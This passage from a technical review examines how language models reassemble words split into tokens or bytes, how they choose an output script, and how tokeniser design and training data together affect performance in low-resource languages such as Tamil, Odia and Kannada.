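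In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced detokenisation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They took 8,933 English words that each have their own token and fed them to the model in two pieces, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". They then compared the hidden state at the second piece, taken just before the final layer, with the model's hidden state for the intact word. The cosine similarity between the two, which they call canonicity, is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

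Splits with higher canonicity tend to change the model's predictions less. The model's top prediction for the next token matches its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. Where a word is split can greatly change the prediction. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

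Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find the components responsible. They copied an internal vector from the model's run on one input and substituted it for the corresponding vector in a run on another. Each experiment paired a split that the model reconstructs well with one that it reconstructs badly, and the two splits shared one piece.

In one set of pairs, both words were split so that they ended in the same piece. For example, the model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or" (canonicity 0.91), but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48). Since the last piece is identical, any difference at that position must come from the first piece through attention. Copying the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the final state towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this patch closed 53% of the gap between the failed and the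 successful split, more than patching any other single component at any layer.

In the other set of pairs, both words began with the same piece. The model reconstructs "folder" well from "fo" and "lder", but not "food" from "fo" and "od". Attention delivers nearly the same signal in both runs, and patching it closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the feed-forward network in the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece's own embedding. This 53% and the earlier 53% come from different pairs, so they cannot be added together.

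Two controls make this more convincing. Attention also links neighbouring words in ordinary text, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention patch on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. They also found that the attention patch raised the model's agreement with the intended word's next token from 3.5% to 27.6%, while a vector from an unrelated word left it at 3.9%. Agreement for the successful splits was 60.4%, so one patch recovers a good part of the effect but far from all.

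Attention carries only a weak signal about the whole word. Three heads account for most of it, and their output has a cosine similarity of just 0.053 with the word's embedding. The feed-forward network has to turn this signal into a representation of the word.

Words split into more pieces take more layers to process. Busigin and Pinter cut words into as many as six pieces and measured the layer at which the last position held enough information to close 80% of the gap. Two-piece words reached that point at layer 2, counting from zero, and six-piece words at layer 6. The third piece added about three layers, and each one after that added less than one. The middle pieces pass information about the first piece along the word. Corrupting all the middle pieces lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

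The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. Models that give attention direct access to the distance between tokens, such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2, took one to five layers for two-piece words. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2, took five to ten. The effect of extra pieces varies too. In BLOOM, which has 30 layers and encodes distance another way, two-piece words took until layer 5, three-piece words until layer 10 and four-piece words until layer 17.

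### Words without a token of their own

In an earlier paper, *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) describe the second stage as a lookup. They argue that a model has an "inner lexicon" much larger than its tokeniser's vocabulary, and that once attention has gathered a word's pieces, the feed-forward networks retrieve the word from this lexicon.

Their most useful experiment for this question tested English words that have no single token. They took the hidden state at a word's last piece and inserted it into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. Llama 2 7B wrote out 77.4% of the words in full when given the state from at least one layer. A word can therefore have a usable internal representation without having its own token, but the other 22.6%, for which no layer worked, seem to lack one.

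Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the feed-forward networks were necessary. They split words such as "eating" before the suffix, found the feed-forward updates that matched the whole word, and removed them. The share of words they could recover from the hidden states fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had little effect.

Busigin and Pinter agree about the two stages but reject the idea of a discrete lookup. When they scaled the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence against a lookup, because they scaled the output after the network had computed it, and adding a stored word vector in growing amounts would also have a gradual effect.

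The disagreement would matter most for rare words. A lexicon has no entry for a word the model has hardly seen, but a network that composes meaning from pieces could still interpret the word if its pieces are meaningful, as "un" and "happiness" are. Single bytes have no meaning to compose, so under both accounts the model should have difficulty with rare words split into bytes.

Models also seem to assemble words in stages. Mehta and colleagues applied the repetition method to parts of words in Qwen3, whose tokeniser splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". After the first layer, the state at "ay" decodes as "Lay", and after the fifth, the state at "la" decodes as the full name. They saw this merging in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

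The decoded states were used to choose and initialise new vocabulary entries, so how well they worked as embeddings indirectly tests detokenisation. They worked poorly in languages that Qwen3 does not officially support, including Amharic, Scottish Gaelic and Southern Sotho. Scottish Gaelic and Southern Sotho use the Latin script, so an unfamiliar script cannot explain the poor results in those two languages, but a lack of training text probably does.

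The results are more encouraging in Odia, which Qwen3 does support. Although Qwen3's tokeniser produces roughly two tokens per Odia character, embeddings made from the decoded states clearly outperformed those made by averaging the pieces. Qwen3 must therefore build some usable units from fragments of letters. The evidence is indirect, because Mehta and colleagues measured test scores after briefly training the new embeddings and did not use patching to isolate the mechanism.

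Kaplan and colleagues found something similar for Arabic in Llama 2, a model trained on very little Arabic. They gave each common Arabic word a single token made from the decoded states. After brief training of the new entries, the model predicted these tokens correctly 40.2% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the words' first pieces before the change. Tokens made by averaging the pieces' embeddings reached 11.7%. The experiment left out words that the model could not decode, so it does not measure how many Arabic words the model recognises.

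### Why bytes should be harder

These findings suggest several reasons to expect a model to handle a script poorly when it receives the text as bytes. This extrapolates from results on English, since nobody has run the same patching experiments on such a script.

The simplest reason fragmented text is harder for a model is the number of pieces. Busigin and Pinter tested words of up to six pieces, but the Kannada word ಕನ್ನಡ can be split into fifteen. If Llama 2 needed one more layer for each piece beyond the sixth, it would finish assembling the word around layer 15, nearly halfway through the network. It could well need fewer layers, since the measured increase was under one layer per extra piece, but the increase could also be larger in words longer than anyone has measured. The model can't use the layers that assemble words to work out what a sentence means.

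Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, saw signs of this in small models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They gave the tokeniser equal amounts of text in all five languages, but it still cut many Arabic words into small fragments. In their twelve-layer models, the layers up to layer 3 mostly reassembled those words. When they trained the models further on a weaker language, the features that changed most did more of this assembly. They conclude that tokenisation partly explains the models' weaker Arabic. This is plausible, but they used only one tokeniser, so they could not check whether Arabic improves with a better one.

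Bytes also carry less information than the pieces in the English experiments. "Po" rules out nearly all English words, but characters in many scripts begin with the byte E0, so it rules out almost nothing. A model presumably has to combine bytes into letters before it can combine letters into words. It might learn to ignore predictable bytes, in which case they would hinder it less than their number suggests.

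Models' byte embeddings appear to receive more than minimal training. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of four recent open models in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*. Only the thirteen byte values that can never occur in valid UTF-8 had embeddings still at their untrained size. The embeddings of all the other bytes used for characters outside basic Latin text were about as large as those of frequent tokens.

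Zhang and colleagues also estimated how often each byte would have appeared as a separate token in training. They ran Qwen3.8's tokeniser on public text and assumed a training set of 36 trillion tokens, the size reported for Qwen3. The median non-English byte would have appeared about 680 million times, but most of those occurrences come from other scripts. A byte that ends a Kannada letter can also end a rare Chinese character or an emoji, and seeing it there does little to teach a model Kannada. The opening byte E0 was among the rarest, appearing fewer than ten million times in a mixture of major languages.

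Whether characters are split completely into bytes also depends on the model. In Qwen3.8, bytes from split characters make up only 2.0% of the tokens in Kannada text but 45% in Amharic. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, another recent Chinese model, they make up 46% in Kannada and 88% in Amharic. Across a typical mixture of languages, 88% of these bytes in Qwen3.8 are continuation bytes. Only two thirds of the bytes in a fully split three-byte character are continuation bytes, so the tokeniser must often merge a character's opening bytes and leave just the last one separate. This merging removes some of the least informative tokens.

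The remaining reason is that the model may have no learned representation of the whole word to recover. In the patching experiments, "poor" already had a trained embedding, and the model had read the word in that form many times. A Kannada word read as bytes has no such embedding. The repetition experiments suggest that a model can do without one if it has seen the word often enough, but it may not have seen enough Kannada. This difficulty comes as much from a lack of data as from the encoding. The missing embedding also prevents researchers from simply rerunning the patching experiments on Kannada, because measuring canonicity requires the intact word as a reference.

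A model that writes a letter byte by byte can also produce a sequence that does not form any character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) proves that this is always possible when a vocabulary contains tokens that are not valid UTF-8 on their own, as the vocabularies of both byte-level BPE and byte-fallback tokenizers do.

### Latin letters in the later layers

Researchers have used a method called the logit lens to study other steps involved in producing text in a particular script. It compares a hidden state from an earlier layer, instead of the last one, with the vocabulary's embeddings to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

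*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) examined the predictions at intermediate layers of Llama 2 7B while the model translated the French word for "door" into Hindi. The correct answer in Latin letters is "darwaza". Between layers 20 and 29, pieces such as "aza" appeared among the predictions before the model settled on Devanagari. The paper calls this latent romanisation and reports it to varying degrees in five Indian languages, Chinese and Georgian. It counted a layer as romanised when a piece of the romanised word had a probability above 0.1. In the middle of a word, a single letter could count as a match, so some matches may be accidental.

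In other experiments, they took the hidden state for a word such as "elephant" from one translation prompt and put it into a prompt for translating "sun". In the early and middle layers, this made the model translate "elephant" instead. The effect was similar whether the original word was in its native script or in Latin letters, so the model seems to encode the concept in much the same way for both. Answers requested in Latin letters also appeared one or two layers earlier than answers in the native script.

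In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found latent romanisation even when neither the input nor the output was in Latin letters. As Llama 2 13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, pieces of the romanised word "kaduva" appeared in its middle and upper layers. The pattern held across five models and several pairs of scripts. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the Latin script is a common base from which models produce other scripts.

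The logit lens alone cannot establish this. It can show a hidden state only as tokens from the vocabulary, and most vocabularies have far more Latin-script tokens than Devanagari or Malayalam ones. A state that encodes how a word sounds might therefore appear as Latin letters even if the model does not use those letters as an intermediate step. The method also works badly on text tokenized as bytes. Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama 2 for their illustration because it has single tokens for Devanagari characters, whereas Llama 3 splits many of them into pieces that make the predictions hard to read.

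### The components that choose a script

Changing the model's hidden states gives stronger evidence. Gurgurov and colleagues took 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in its native script and in Latin letters, and averaged the hidden states for each version. At every layer, they subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to the hidden states while the model generates text switches the script of the output and largely preserves the meaning.

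A direction built from Hindi and Arabic also worked on other languages, in most cases turning output in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin letters. The opposite direction sometimes switched Polish output to Cyrillic, Indonesian to Thai and French to Arabic. The model therefore seems to represent a general distinction between Latin and non-Latin text, with something else determining which non-Latin script it produces.

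The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. Among the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, they found five in the upper layers with large effects on the choice between Latin letters and Devanagari. They gave the model questions in romanised Hindi and replaced those five heads' outputs with the ones they produced for the same questions in Devanagari.

| Heads replaced in Llama 3.1 8B | Direction of change | First token only | Every token |
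|---|---|---|---|
| The five strongest | Latin to Devanagari | 36% | 100% |
| The five strongest | Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |
| Five random heads | Either | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers switched off the ten strongest attention heads in a test with 70 prompts, 20% of the answers that should have been in Devanagari came out in Latin letters, while no Latin answers changed to Devanagari. Latin output appears to be the default, and these heads help to override it. Replacing only the three strongest heads had no effect, so the heads work together.

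Attention heads identified using Hindi and Arabic also switched the script in most tests on Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese. The substituted outputs come from a run on the same question, so they may carry some of its content as well as the script. The switch can also change the language, as when a Marathi request for a short story produced one in romanised Hindi. In Llama 3.1 70B, ten heads had a weaker effect, perhaps because the task is spread over more heads in the larger model.

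If script choice happens this late, a model could work out a correct answer and still write it badly in an unfamiliar script. This is still a guess for Odia or Kannada, because the languages tested all have established romanisations and substantial training text.

### Do two scripts share one representation?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a model represents the same sentence similarly in two scripts. Both measure overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Both also use sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of tens of thousands. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

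In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found little overlap between the language-specific neurons and features for text in its native script and those for the same text in Latin letters. They identified these by measuring how often each neuron or feature was active in each language and keeping those active mainly in a few languages. The overlap between the native-script and romanised sets was mostly below 0.3, and the romanised sets had almost no overlap with English. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set. The pattern persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which can translate romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand that text does not explain it.

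In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) found much more overlap in Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. Karne ran 30 sentences in both scripts through five Gemma 3 models and compared all the features active at the last token. The overlap averaged 0.58 between the two versions of a sentence and 0.28 between unrelated sentences. If both versions activate the same number of features, 0.58 means that about 73% of the features active for one are also active for the other. The overlap between versions rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from 0.42 to 0.21.

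Both results can be true because the studies selected different features. Verma and colleagues kept only features that respond to particular languages. This excludes features active in every language, where one would expect to find shared meaning. Karne counted every active feature. A model that uses some features to track the script and others to represent the content would produce both results.

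Verma and colleagues' data fit this explanation. The neurons their method selected for both native and romanised text carried more information about a language's family, grammar and sounds than the neurons tied to one script. When they replaced the activity of neurons specific to native-script Hindi with average values from English, Llama 3.2 1B began to write fluent English. Doing the same to the neurons common to both scripts changed perplexity by only about 5%. The script-specific neurons evidently help determine the output language, which they can do without holding the sentence's meaning. Karne made no such intervention, so it is unknown whether the features common to the two Serbian versions affect what the model writes.

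The texts differed as well. Serbian readers use both scripts every day, and Gemma was probably trained on plenty of each. Verma and colleagues romanised their text with a standard conversion program, whose output can look quite unlike the Hindi people type in Latin letters, so some of the separation they found may come from unusual spelling.

Harrasse and colleagues found that in their twelve-layer models, features in the middle layers responded to several languages, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one. A model trained without any English had the same pattern, but half of its training text was French and German, which also use Latin script.

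If scripts that the tokeniser splits into bytes also follow this pattern, a repair could focus on how text enters and leaves the model and reuse the middle layers already trained on English. The Serbian result is the best evidence that a change of script does not have to prevent this reuse, but it involves two well-supported scripts. Karne also kept the token counts of the two versions similar, so the letters changed but the tokeniser split the text about as finely in both.

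## Training experiments that separate encoding from data

Researchers can separate the effects of encoding and data by training models that differ in only one of the two. Meister and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 123 language models and 54 tokenisers.

### One training text, 54 tokenisers

The models in the main comparison differed only in their tokeniser. They all had the same architecture, with 1.27 billion weights, and the same training text and budget of about 9.2 billion tokens. Two of the tokenisers came from existing models, Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo. Meister and colleagues trained the other 52, varying the algorithm, the pattern that splits text before merging, the encoding of characters and the mix of languages. All the vocabularies had about 128,000 entries.

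The training text totaled 25 gigabytes. English made up 37% of it, thirty other languages 33%, and mathematics and code the rest. The amounts per language varied widely, with 4.5 gigabytes of Russian but only 32 megabytes of Hindi, 24 of Bengali and 17 of Tamil. A Bengali sentence in the FLORES test set averages 356 bytes, so 24 megabytes is only about 67,000 sentences. The text included no Kannada or Odia. The models were too small to beat guessing on Belebele, so the main results are in bits per byte (BPB), which measures how well the models predict text, not how well they answer questions.

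Changing the tokeniser changed the bits per byte of all 31 languages by more than retraining with a different random seed. The effect tended to be larger in languages with less training text (a rank correlation of −0.52 between a language's share of the text and the spread of its scores). The correlation is almost the same in bits per sentence (−0.54), so it doesn't come from differences in bytes per character. Measured in bits per sentence, Bengali and Tamil were the most sensitive to the choice of tokeniser.

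Some of this pattern may be noise, because scores in low-data languages also vary more between random seeds. Considered separately, whether a language uses a non-Latin script explains 17% of the variation in sensitivity, and the amount of text explains 8%. Both figures change a lot depending on which other variables are included, so 31 languages are too few to separate the two effects.

Differences between languages account for 99.4% of the variance in bits per byte (BPB) in the study, but this figure does not measure how much of the performance gap is caused by data. The same FLORES sentence averages 124 bytes in Chinese and 356 in Bengali, so a model that needed the same number of bits to predict each version would have nearly three times the BPB in Chinese. The 99.4% includes all such differences and would be high even if every language had the same amount of text. The variance not explained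 by language is small partly because only three of the 54 tokenisers learned their vocabulary from English alone.

### Leaving a language out of the vocabulary

Three of the experiments by Meister and colleagues come closest to the situation of Kannada in an English-centred model. When they built the vocabulary from English only and trained the model on the usual multilingual text, average bits per byte (BPB) over the 31 languages rose by 0.0386. This increase was about 33 times the variation between random seeds and the largest effect among the 25 single changes they tested. Building the vocabulary from the six largest languages raised the average by 0.0202, and building it from the 21 largest raised it by 0.0121.

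Every language did worse when its text was missing from the tokeniser's training data. The penalty was 0.264 for Chinese, 0.088 for Korean and less for all the others, so Chinese alone contributes roughly a fifth of the 0.0386 average. For the ten languages with the least training text, which include Tamil, Bengali and Hindi, the penalty averaged 0.033. In Bengali, that would be about 12 extra bits per sentence, compared with GPT-2's total loss of about 143 bits on an English FLORES sentence.

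These penalties partly reflect differences in the amount of training text, as well as encoding. The training budget was fixed in tokens, so a tokeniser that split a language more finely also gave the model less text in that language, typically 82% as much. The reduction was larger for Tamil. With the English-only tokeniser, its share of the text the model trained on was 41% below its share of the collection.

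Covering the smaller languages barely hurt performance on the larger ones. Replacing the six-language vocabulary with one built from all 31 lowered BPB in 30 of the languages, and the change in English was smaller than the variation between seeds.

### Giving low-data languages more vocabulary

Even if leaving a language out of the vocabulary hurts it, adding vocabulary may not help. For five tokeniser designs, Meister and colleagues gave the thirty non-English languages equal shares of the tokeniser's training text instead of shares proportional to the available text. In all five, average results for the 15 languages with the smallest original shares worsened by 0.003 to 0.018.

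They then tried a more extreme version, giving the largest shares of the tokeniser's text to the languages with the least text for training the model. Tamil received the most, and its tokens per word fell by 62%. They trained this model for longer so that it saw about as much text in total as the reference model, but its Tamil and Bengali still became far worse.

| Language | Change in BPB with repeated training text | Change in BPB with text read only once |
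|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Hebrew | +0.072 | within 0.01 of zero |
| Korean | +0.047 | within 0.01 of zero |
| Average of 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

The increase in Bengali amounts to 93 bits per sentence. Tamil's penalty for being left out was at most 0.088, since only Chinese and Korean had penalties that high. Too much vocabulary therefore hurt Tamil at least three times as much as having almost none.

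Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little text to train the embeddings of the added entries. Their follow-up tests support this only in part. Entries that appeared ten times or fewer in training made up 2.6% of the Tamil tokens in the test, and they explain at most 13.6% of the rise, even if every bit used to predict them is counted towards it. The damage is not confined to rare entries, because tokens that were in both vocabularies and about equally frequent in training also became harder to predict, requiring 1.61 times as many bits.

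Repetition explains more of Tamil's increase. The data loader went through the training text two to three times, which is common when text is scarce, and about half of the increase disappeared when the models never saw the same document twice. This would be expected if the models overfit, learning particular passages instead of general patterns. One possibility, though only a guess, is that longer tokens make overfitting worse because each occurs in fewer contexts, so even a familiar token often follows an unfamiliar one.

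Across the 54 tokenisers, fewer tokens per word are associated with better predictions on average over all languages, but with worse predictions in Tamil.

Building the vocabulary from more languages did the most harm to languages with no training text. In four comparisons, Meister and colleagues built the vocabulary from many more languages without adding any of the new ones to the model's training text. Average BPB over 183 languages outside the training text rose by 0.20 to 0.42. The model rarely or never trains on the new vocabulary entries, but it does train on single bytes, because other languages use them too.

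Seventeen megabytes of Tamil is tiny by the standards of a commercial model. With more text, the vocabulary should be able to grow much larger before extra entries start to do harm. These results therefore don't show that OpenAI was wrong to give Indian languages more of GPT-4o's vocabulary.

### A large model switched to bytes

The most drastic way to change a trained model's encoding is to remove its vocabulary. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, keeping only the 256 bytes and some special symbols. They initially left the rest of the network unchanged, then trained the whole model further on 4.77 gigabytes of Chinese and English text. Unlike byte-patching models, the resulting model has no component that groups bytes before the main network processes them.

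Chinese is a useful comparison for Indian scripts because its characters also take three bytes each. In the original model, 99.4% of Chinese characters had never appeared as separate bytes. Before any further training, the converted model's BPB on Chinese text was 3.02, compared with 0.778 for the original. The network had lost none of its earlier training but could no longer use much of it on Chinese text.

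English recovered within the first 100 training steps, while Chinese took nearly the whole run. In a small test partway through the run, the model could not give the Chinese term for any of twelve English technical terms, such as "hash table". When the researchers asked about the same terms in English and required an answer in Chinese, it answered eleven correctly. The model had retained the knowledge and could write Chinese, but had not fully reconnected Chinese words to their meanings. After training on more text, it gave all twelve terms.

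The finished model was close to the original in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and much better at inserting, deleting and swapping characters. It scored about 4.5 points lower on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, and lost some facts about individual characters. Without written reasoning, its accuracy at choosing a character with the same pronunciation as another fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. It produced only about a quarter as many Chinese characters per second. A large model can therefore read and write a three-byte script one byte at a time, at least when it has gigabytes of text to relearn from.

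The researchers also tested the model on 22 languages, nearly all of them absent from the further training. For each language, the model had to copy a sentence, translate a sentence into that language and answer a question about a capital city. The researchers classed an output as acceptable if it was in the right script and did not repeat endlessly.

| | Original model | Byte model, no written reasoning | Byte model, with written reasoning |
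|---|---|---|---|
| Languages copied exactly | 21–22 | 22 | 22 |
| Languages with the right capital | 22 | 13 | 14 |
| Languages with acceptable output | 21–22 | 11 | 13 |

The model performed acceptably in eleven languages, including Russian, Arabic, Japanese and Vietnamese. It failed in others, including Greek, Korean, Thai, Hebrew and the Indian languages. It answered "Hindi" when asked in Hindi for the capital of India.

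Zhang and colleagues conclude that the byte encoding works and the failing languages lack data, because the model could copy text in all 22 languages. Copying is weak evidence, since a model can repeat a string of bytes without recognising any words in it. The original model also handled all 22 languages well, so it must have learned from a good deal of text in them, and the failing languages lack only text in the new encoding.

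The main alternative explanation is forgetting, since training on only Chinese and English could have damaged the model's Greek or Hindi regardless of the encoding. Training Qwen3.8 further on the same text with its old vocabulary would test this, but Zhang and colleagues did not do so.

Two results make forgetting less likely to be the main cause. The conversion ruined the model's Chinese before any further training, and presumably did the same to its Hindi and Greek. The model's Greek, Korean, Ukrainian and Indonesian also became acceptable when it reasoned in writing before answering, so it had not lost these languages completely. But its Arabic and Vietnamese got worse with written reasoning because it got stuck repeating itself. With three items per language, some of these changes could be due to chance.

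More surprisingly, many languages worked without targeted retraining. If the conversion also damaged the model's Russian and Arabic, training it to read bytes in Chinese and English largely repaired them. The successes and failures don't divide clearly by script. Arabic, which has its own alphabet, succeeded, while Indonesian, which uses the same letters as English, failed without written reasoning.

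### Changing only the written form

Other researchers have trained small models on the same text written or divided in different ways. H and De Nardi (2026), in *When Multilingual Evaluation Assumptions Fail*, compared BPE with a method that builds tokens from written syllables, such as a consonant together with its vowel sign. They tested both on detecting polarity in Hindi, Nepali, Urdu and Arabic text, using the same architecture, data and training. BPE did worse by up to 27 points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives every class equal weight. The largest gap was for Nepali. Training was also unstable with BPE, so some of the gap may come from runs that went badly rather than from a lasting disadvantage. Still, the training data was identical, so the way the tokeniser divided the text must have caused the difference.

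Even the encoding of single bytes can matter. *Bit-level BPE* (Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki, 2025) trained small translation models with Llama 2's tokeniser, which splits many Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters into three bytes. A modified version divided the 24 bits of each of these characters into groups of six, nine and nine instead of three groups of eight. Neighbouring characters often share the first six bits, so the tokeniser writes those bits once and omits them until they change.

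The change shortened the text by only 1% to 3%, but in translation from Japanese to Korean, outputs containing invalid characters fell from 1,522 out of 5,000 to 121. The new groups probably leave the model fewer ways to form an invalid character. The models were very small, with 65 million weights, and more than half of their Chinese translations were empty with either encoding. The result shows that weak models have trouble writing byte sequences correctly, but it is a poor guide to how serious the problem is in large models.

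#### Rewriting text in Latin letters

Transliteration changes a text's script without changing its language. Testing it on an existing English-centred model does not isolate the effect of encoding, because people often type languages such as Hindi in Latin letters online. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026) points out that training data includes some of this romanised text. Romanised Hindi can therefore benefit from both a better encoding and relevant training data.

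Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, avoided this problem by training 16 models from scratch. They took four groups of eight languages and trained one model per group on each of four versions of the text: the native script, a phonetic alphabet, Latin letters and a cipher. The cipher shifts the letters of the romanised text by a different amount in each language, so the languages share an alphabet but not recognisable words. With a shift of four, for example, "apple" becomes "ettpi". They then trained each model further on three tasks in a range of languages, many of them new to the model.

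The table gives average scores in new languages for the models that first learned from eight European languages in Latin script.

| Form of the text | Finding names (F1) | Parts of speech (F1) | Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native script | 66.1 | 77.6 | 56.4 |
| Phonetic alphabet | 68.0 | 87.1 | 59.4 |
| Latin letters | 72.7 | 88.5 | 61.7 |
| Cipher | 68.2 | 88.0 | 60.2 |

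Latin letters gave the best results in new languages in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and language group. But the cipher achieved 95% of the improvement in tagging parts of speech, about 70% in sentence inference and a third in finding names, so much of the benefit came from using letters the model knew. Finding names benefited more from real Latin spelling, presumably because the same name looks similar in many languages.

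Jung and colleagues' tokenisers replaced unfamiliar characters with unknown-word tokens, so the model couldn't tell which characters they were. Byte fallback keeps that information, so romanisation may help less with tokenisers that use byte fallback. Romanisation would still shorten the token sequence, which could help in other ways.

The experiments also covered languages included in the initial training. One group contained related languages in six scripts, including Odia, Bengali and Hindi. When the model had trained on these languages and its vocabulary covered their characters, switching to Latin letters improved the average score by less than half a point on each task. A script was a serious obstacle only when the model had not learned it.

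Romanisation also loses information. Jayakumar and colleagues note that different words can share a romanised spelling and one word can have several, which makes it difficult to convert the output back to the original script. The loss is worst in Chinese, where many characters with different meanings sound alike.

### Vocabulary for languages added later

A developer may want a vocabulary that covers languages the model will learn only after its main training. Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*, tested such vocabularies with models for three regions: Europe, Asia, and the Middle East and India. For each region, they compared two tokenisers with 250,000 entries each, one built only from the region's languages and a "universal" one built from 62 languages. They then trained the models further on languages from all three regions.

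A separate AI model judged the answers against reference answers. In the added languages, the win rate was 18.9 percentage points higher for models with the universal tokeniser than for those with the regional one. In the original languages, the difference was 0.3 points. The universal tokeniser also helped when the models learned one of seven languages missing from both tokenisers, such as Sinhala and Kazakh, but by at most five points.

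With the universal tokeniser, Abagyan and colleagues also moved 5% of the main training mixture from English to the added languages, so that the new vocabulary entries would receive some training. Those models therefore had both a better vocabulary and an early start on the languages, so the experiment did not test encoding alone. Abagyan and colleagues report that the universal tokeniser still made later learning significantly easier when they removed this extra text.

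The broader vocabulary slightly reduced performance in some languages. Before the further training, average accuracy on Belebele was 0.5 points higher with the universal tokeniser in the European model, but 1.6 points lower in the Middle Eastern and Indian one.

Abagyan and colleagues also compared ways of weighting languages in the tokeniser's training text, testing only European languages in the European model. These languages did slightly worse when every language except English had equal weight than when the weights took the available data into account. This seems to agree with Meister and colleagues' result on equal shares, but it does not show that extra vocabulary hurts low-data languages. The European languages may have done worse because equal weights gave some of their vocabulary to languages from other regions.

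### How encoding and data interact

In one follow-up experiment, Meister and colleagues varied both causes, vocabulary and training data. They trained models with the ordinary vocabulary and with the one that favoured Tamil, each on the original text and on a mixture with more Tamil (about 2.6 times as much, judging by the token counts). The figures are Tamil's BPB relative to the model with the ordinary vocabulary and original text.

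| | Original amount of Tamil | About 2.6 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vocabulary | 0 | −0.052 |
| Vocabulary favouring Tamil | +0.267 | +0.181 |

The additional text lowered BPB by 0.052 with the ordinary vocabulary and by 0.086 with the larger Tamil one. It helped more when the model had more Tamil vocabulary to learn, but not nearly enough to make up for the damage. The best vocabulary size for a language seems to depend on how much text in that language the model will see.

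The same figures give a rough estimate of how much of the harm from an English-only vocabulary comes from lost data. If Tamil's BPB responds to less text as it does to more, a 41% cut in text would raise BPB by about 0.03, close to the average penalty of 0.033 for leaving out the ten lowest-data languages. A large part of Tamil's penalty could therefore come from the fixed token budget, which reduced the amount of Tamil text in training. A developer could reduce that part by budgeting training in bytes or sentences instead of tokens.

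The experiments disagree most clearly about the effect of including vocabulary for languages with no training text. Meister and colleagues found that it made their models' predictions much worse, whereas Abagyan and colleagues found that it helped. The results are compatible if untrained entries do harm at first but become useful once the model learns the language. Meister and colleagues did not train their models further on the new languages, so they could not tell whether the harm would disappear.

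The experiments also differ widely in how much fragmented text seems to matter. H and De Nardi found a gap of up to 27 points, while Qwen3.8 scored less than five points lower on a Chinese exam after losing its entire vocabulary. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but model size and the amount of training text probably explain much of the difference. A large model trained on gigabytes of Chinese can learn to read bytes well. A language like Odia may have too little text for this, so a poor encoding is likely to do more damage. Extra vocabulary also needs text to train it and, as in Tamil, adding entries without enough text can make a model worse.

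## Further training of a whole model with new vocabulary

The simplest way to make a specialist model is to adapt an existing one to a single language. The developer adds tokens for the language to the vocabulary, gives each one an embedding, and trains the model further on text in that language (continued pretraining). This costs far less than building a new model and reuses what the existing one has learned. The developer has to choose which tokens to add, how to initialize their embeddings, and which of the model's weights to train.

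### Which tokens to add

Most developers run BPE on text in the target language and add the most frequent tokens to the model's vocabulary. Mehta and colleagues compared this with Tokens2Words, a method from Kaplan and colleagues that adds a word only if the model can write it out from the hidden state at the word's last existing token. That hidden state can then be used to initialize the new token's embedding.

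Researchers adapted Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights, to fourteen languages one at a time. Seven use the Latin script, and the others include Hindi, Odia, Burmese and Amharic. The candidate words for each language's new vocabulary came from 1,000 or 10,000 passages of text.

When BPE and Tokens2Words added the same number of tokens, BPE sometimes shortened the text more, but it lowered accuracy much more, by up to 60 points in Odia topic classification. The starting embeddings could explain part of the difference, but the choice of tokens also matters, because Tokens2Words still gave a better balance of accuracy and text length in five badly encoded languages when both sets of tokens started from the same simple averages.

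Tokens2Words can add only whole words that occur in the sample, and in low-resource languages at least a third of the candidates fail the test. Mehta and colleagues therefore extended it to parts of words that the model recognises. Their version, FragMend, found two to three times as many tokens in 1,000 passages.

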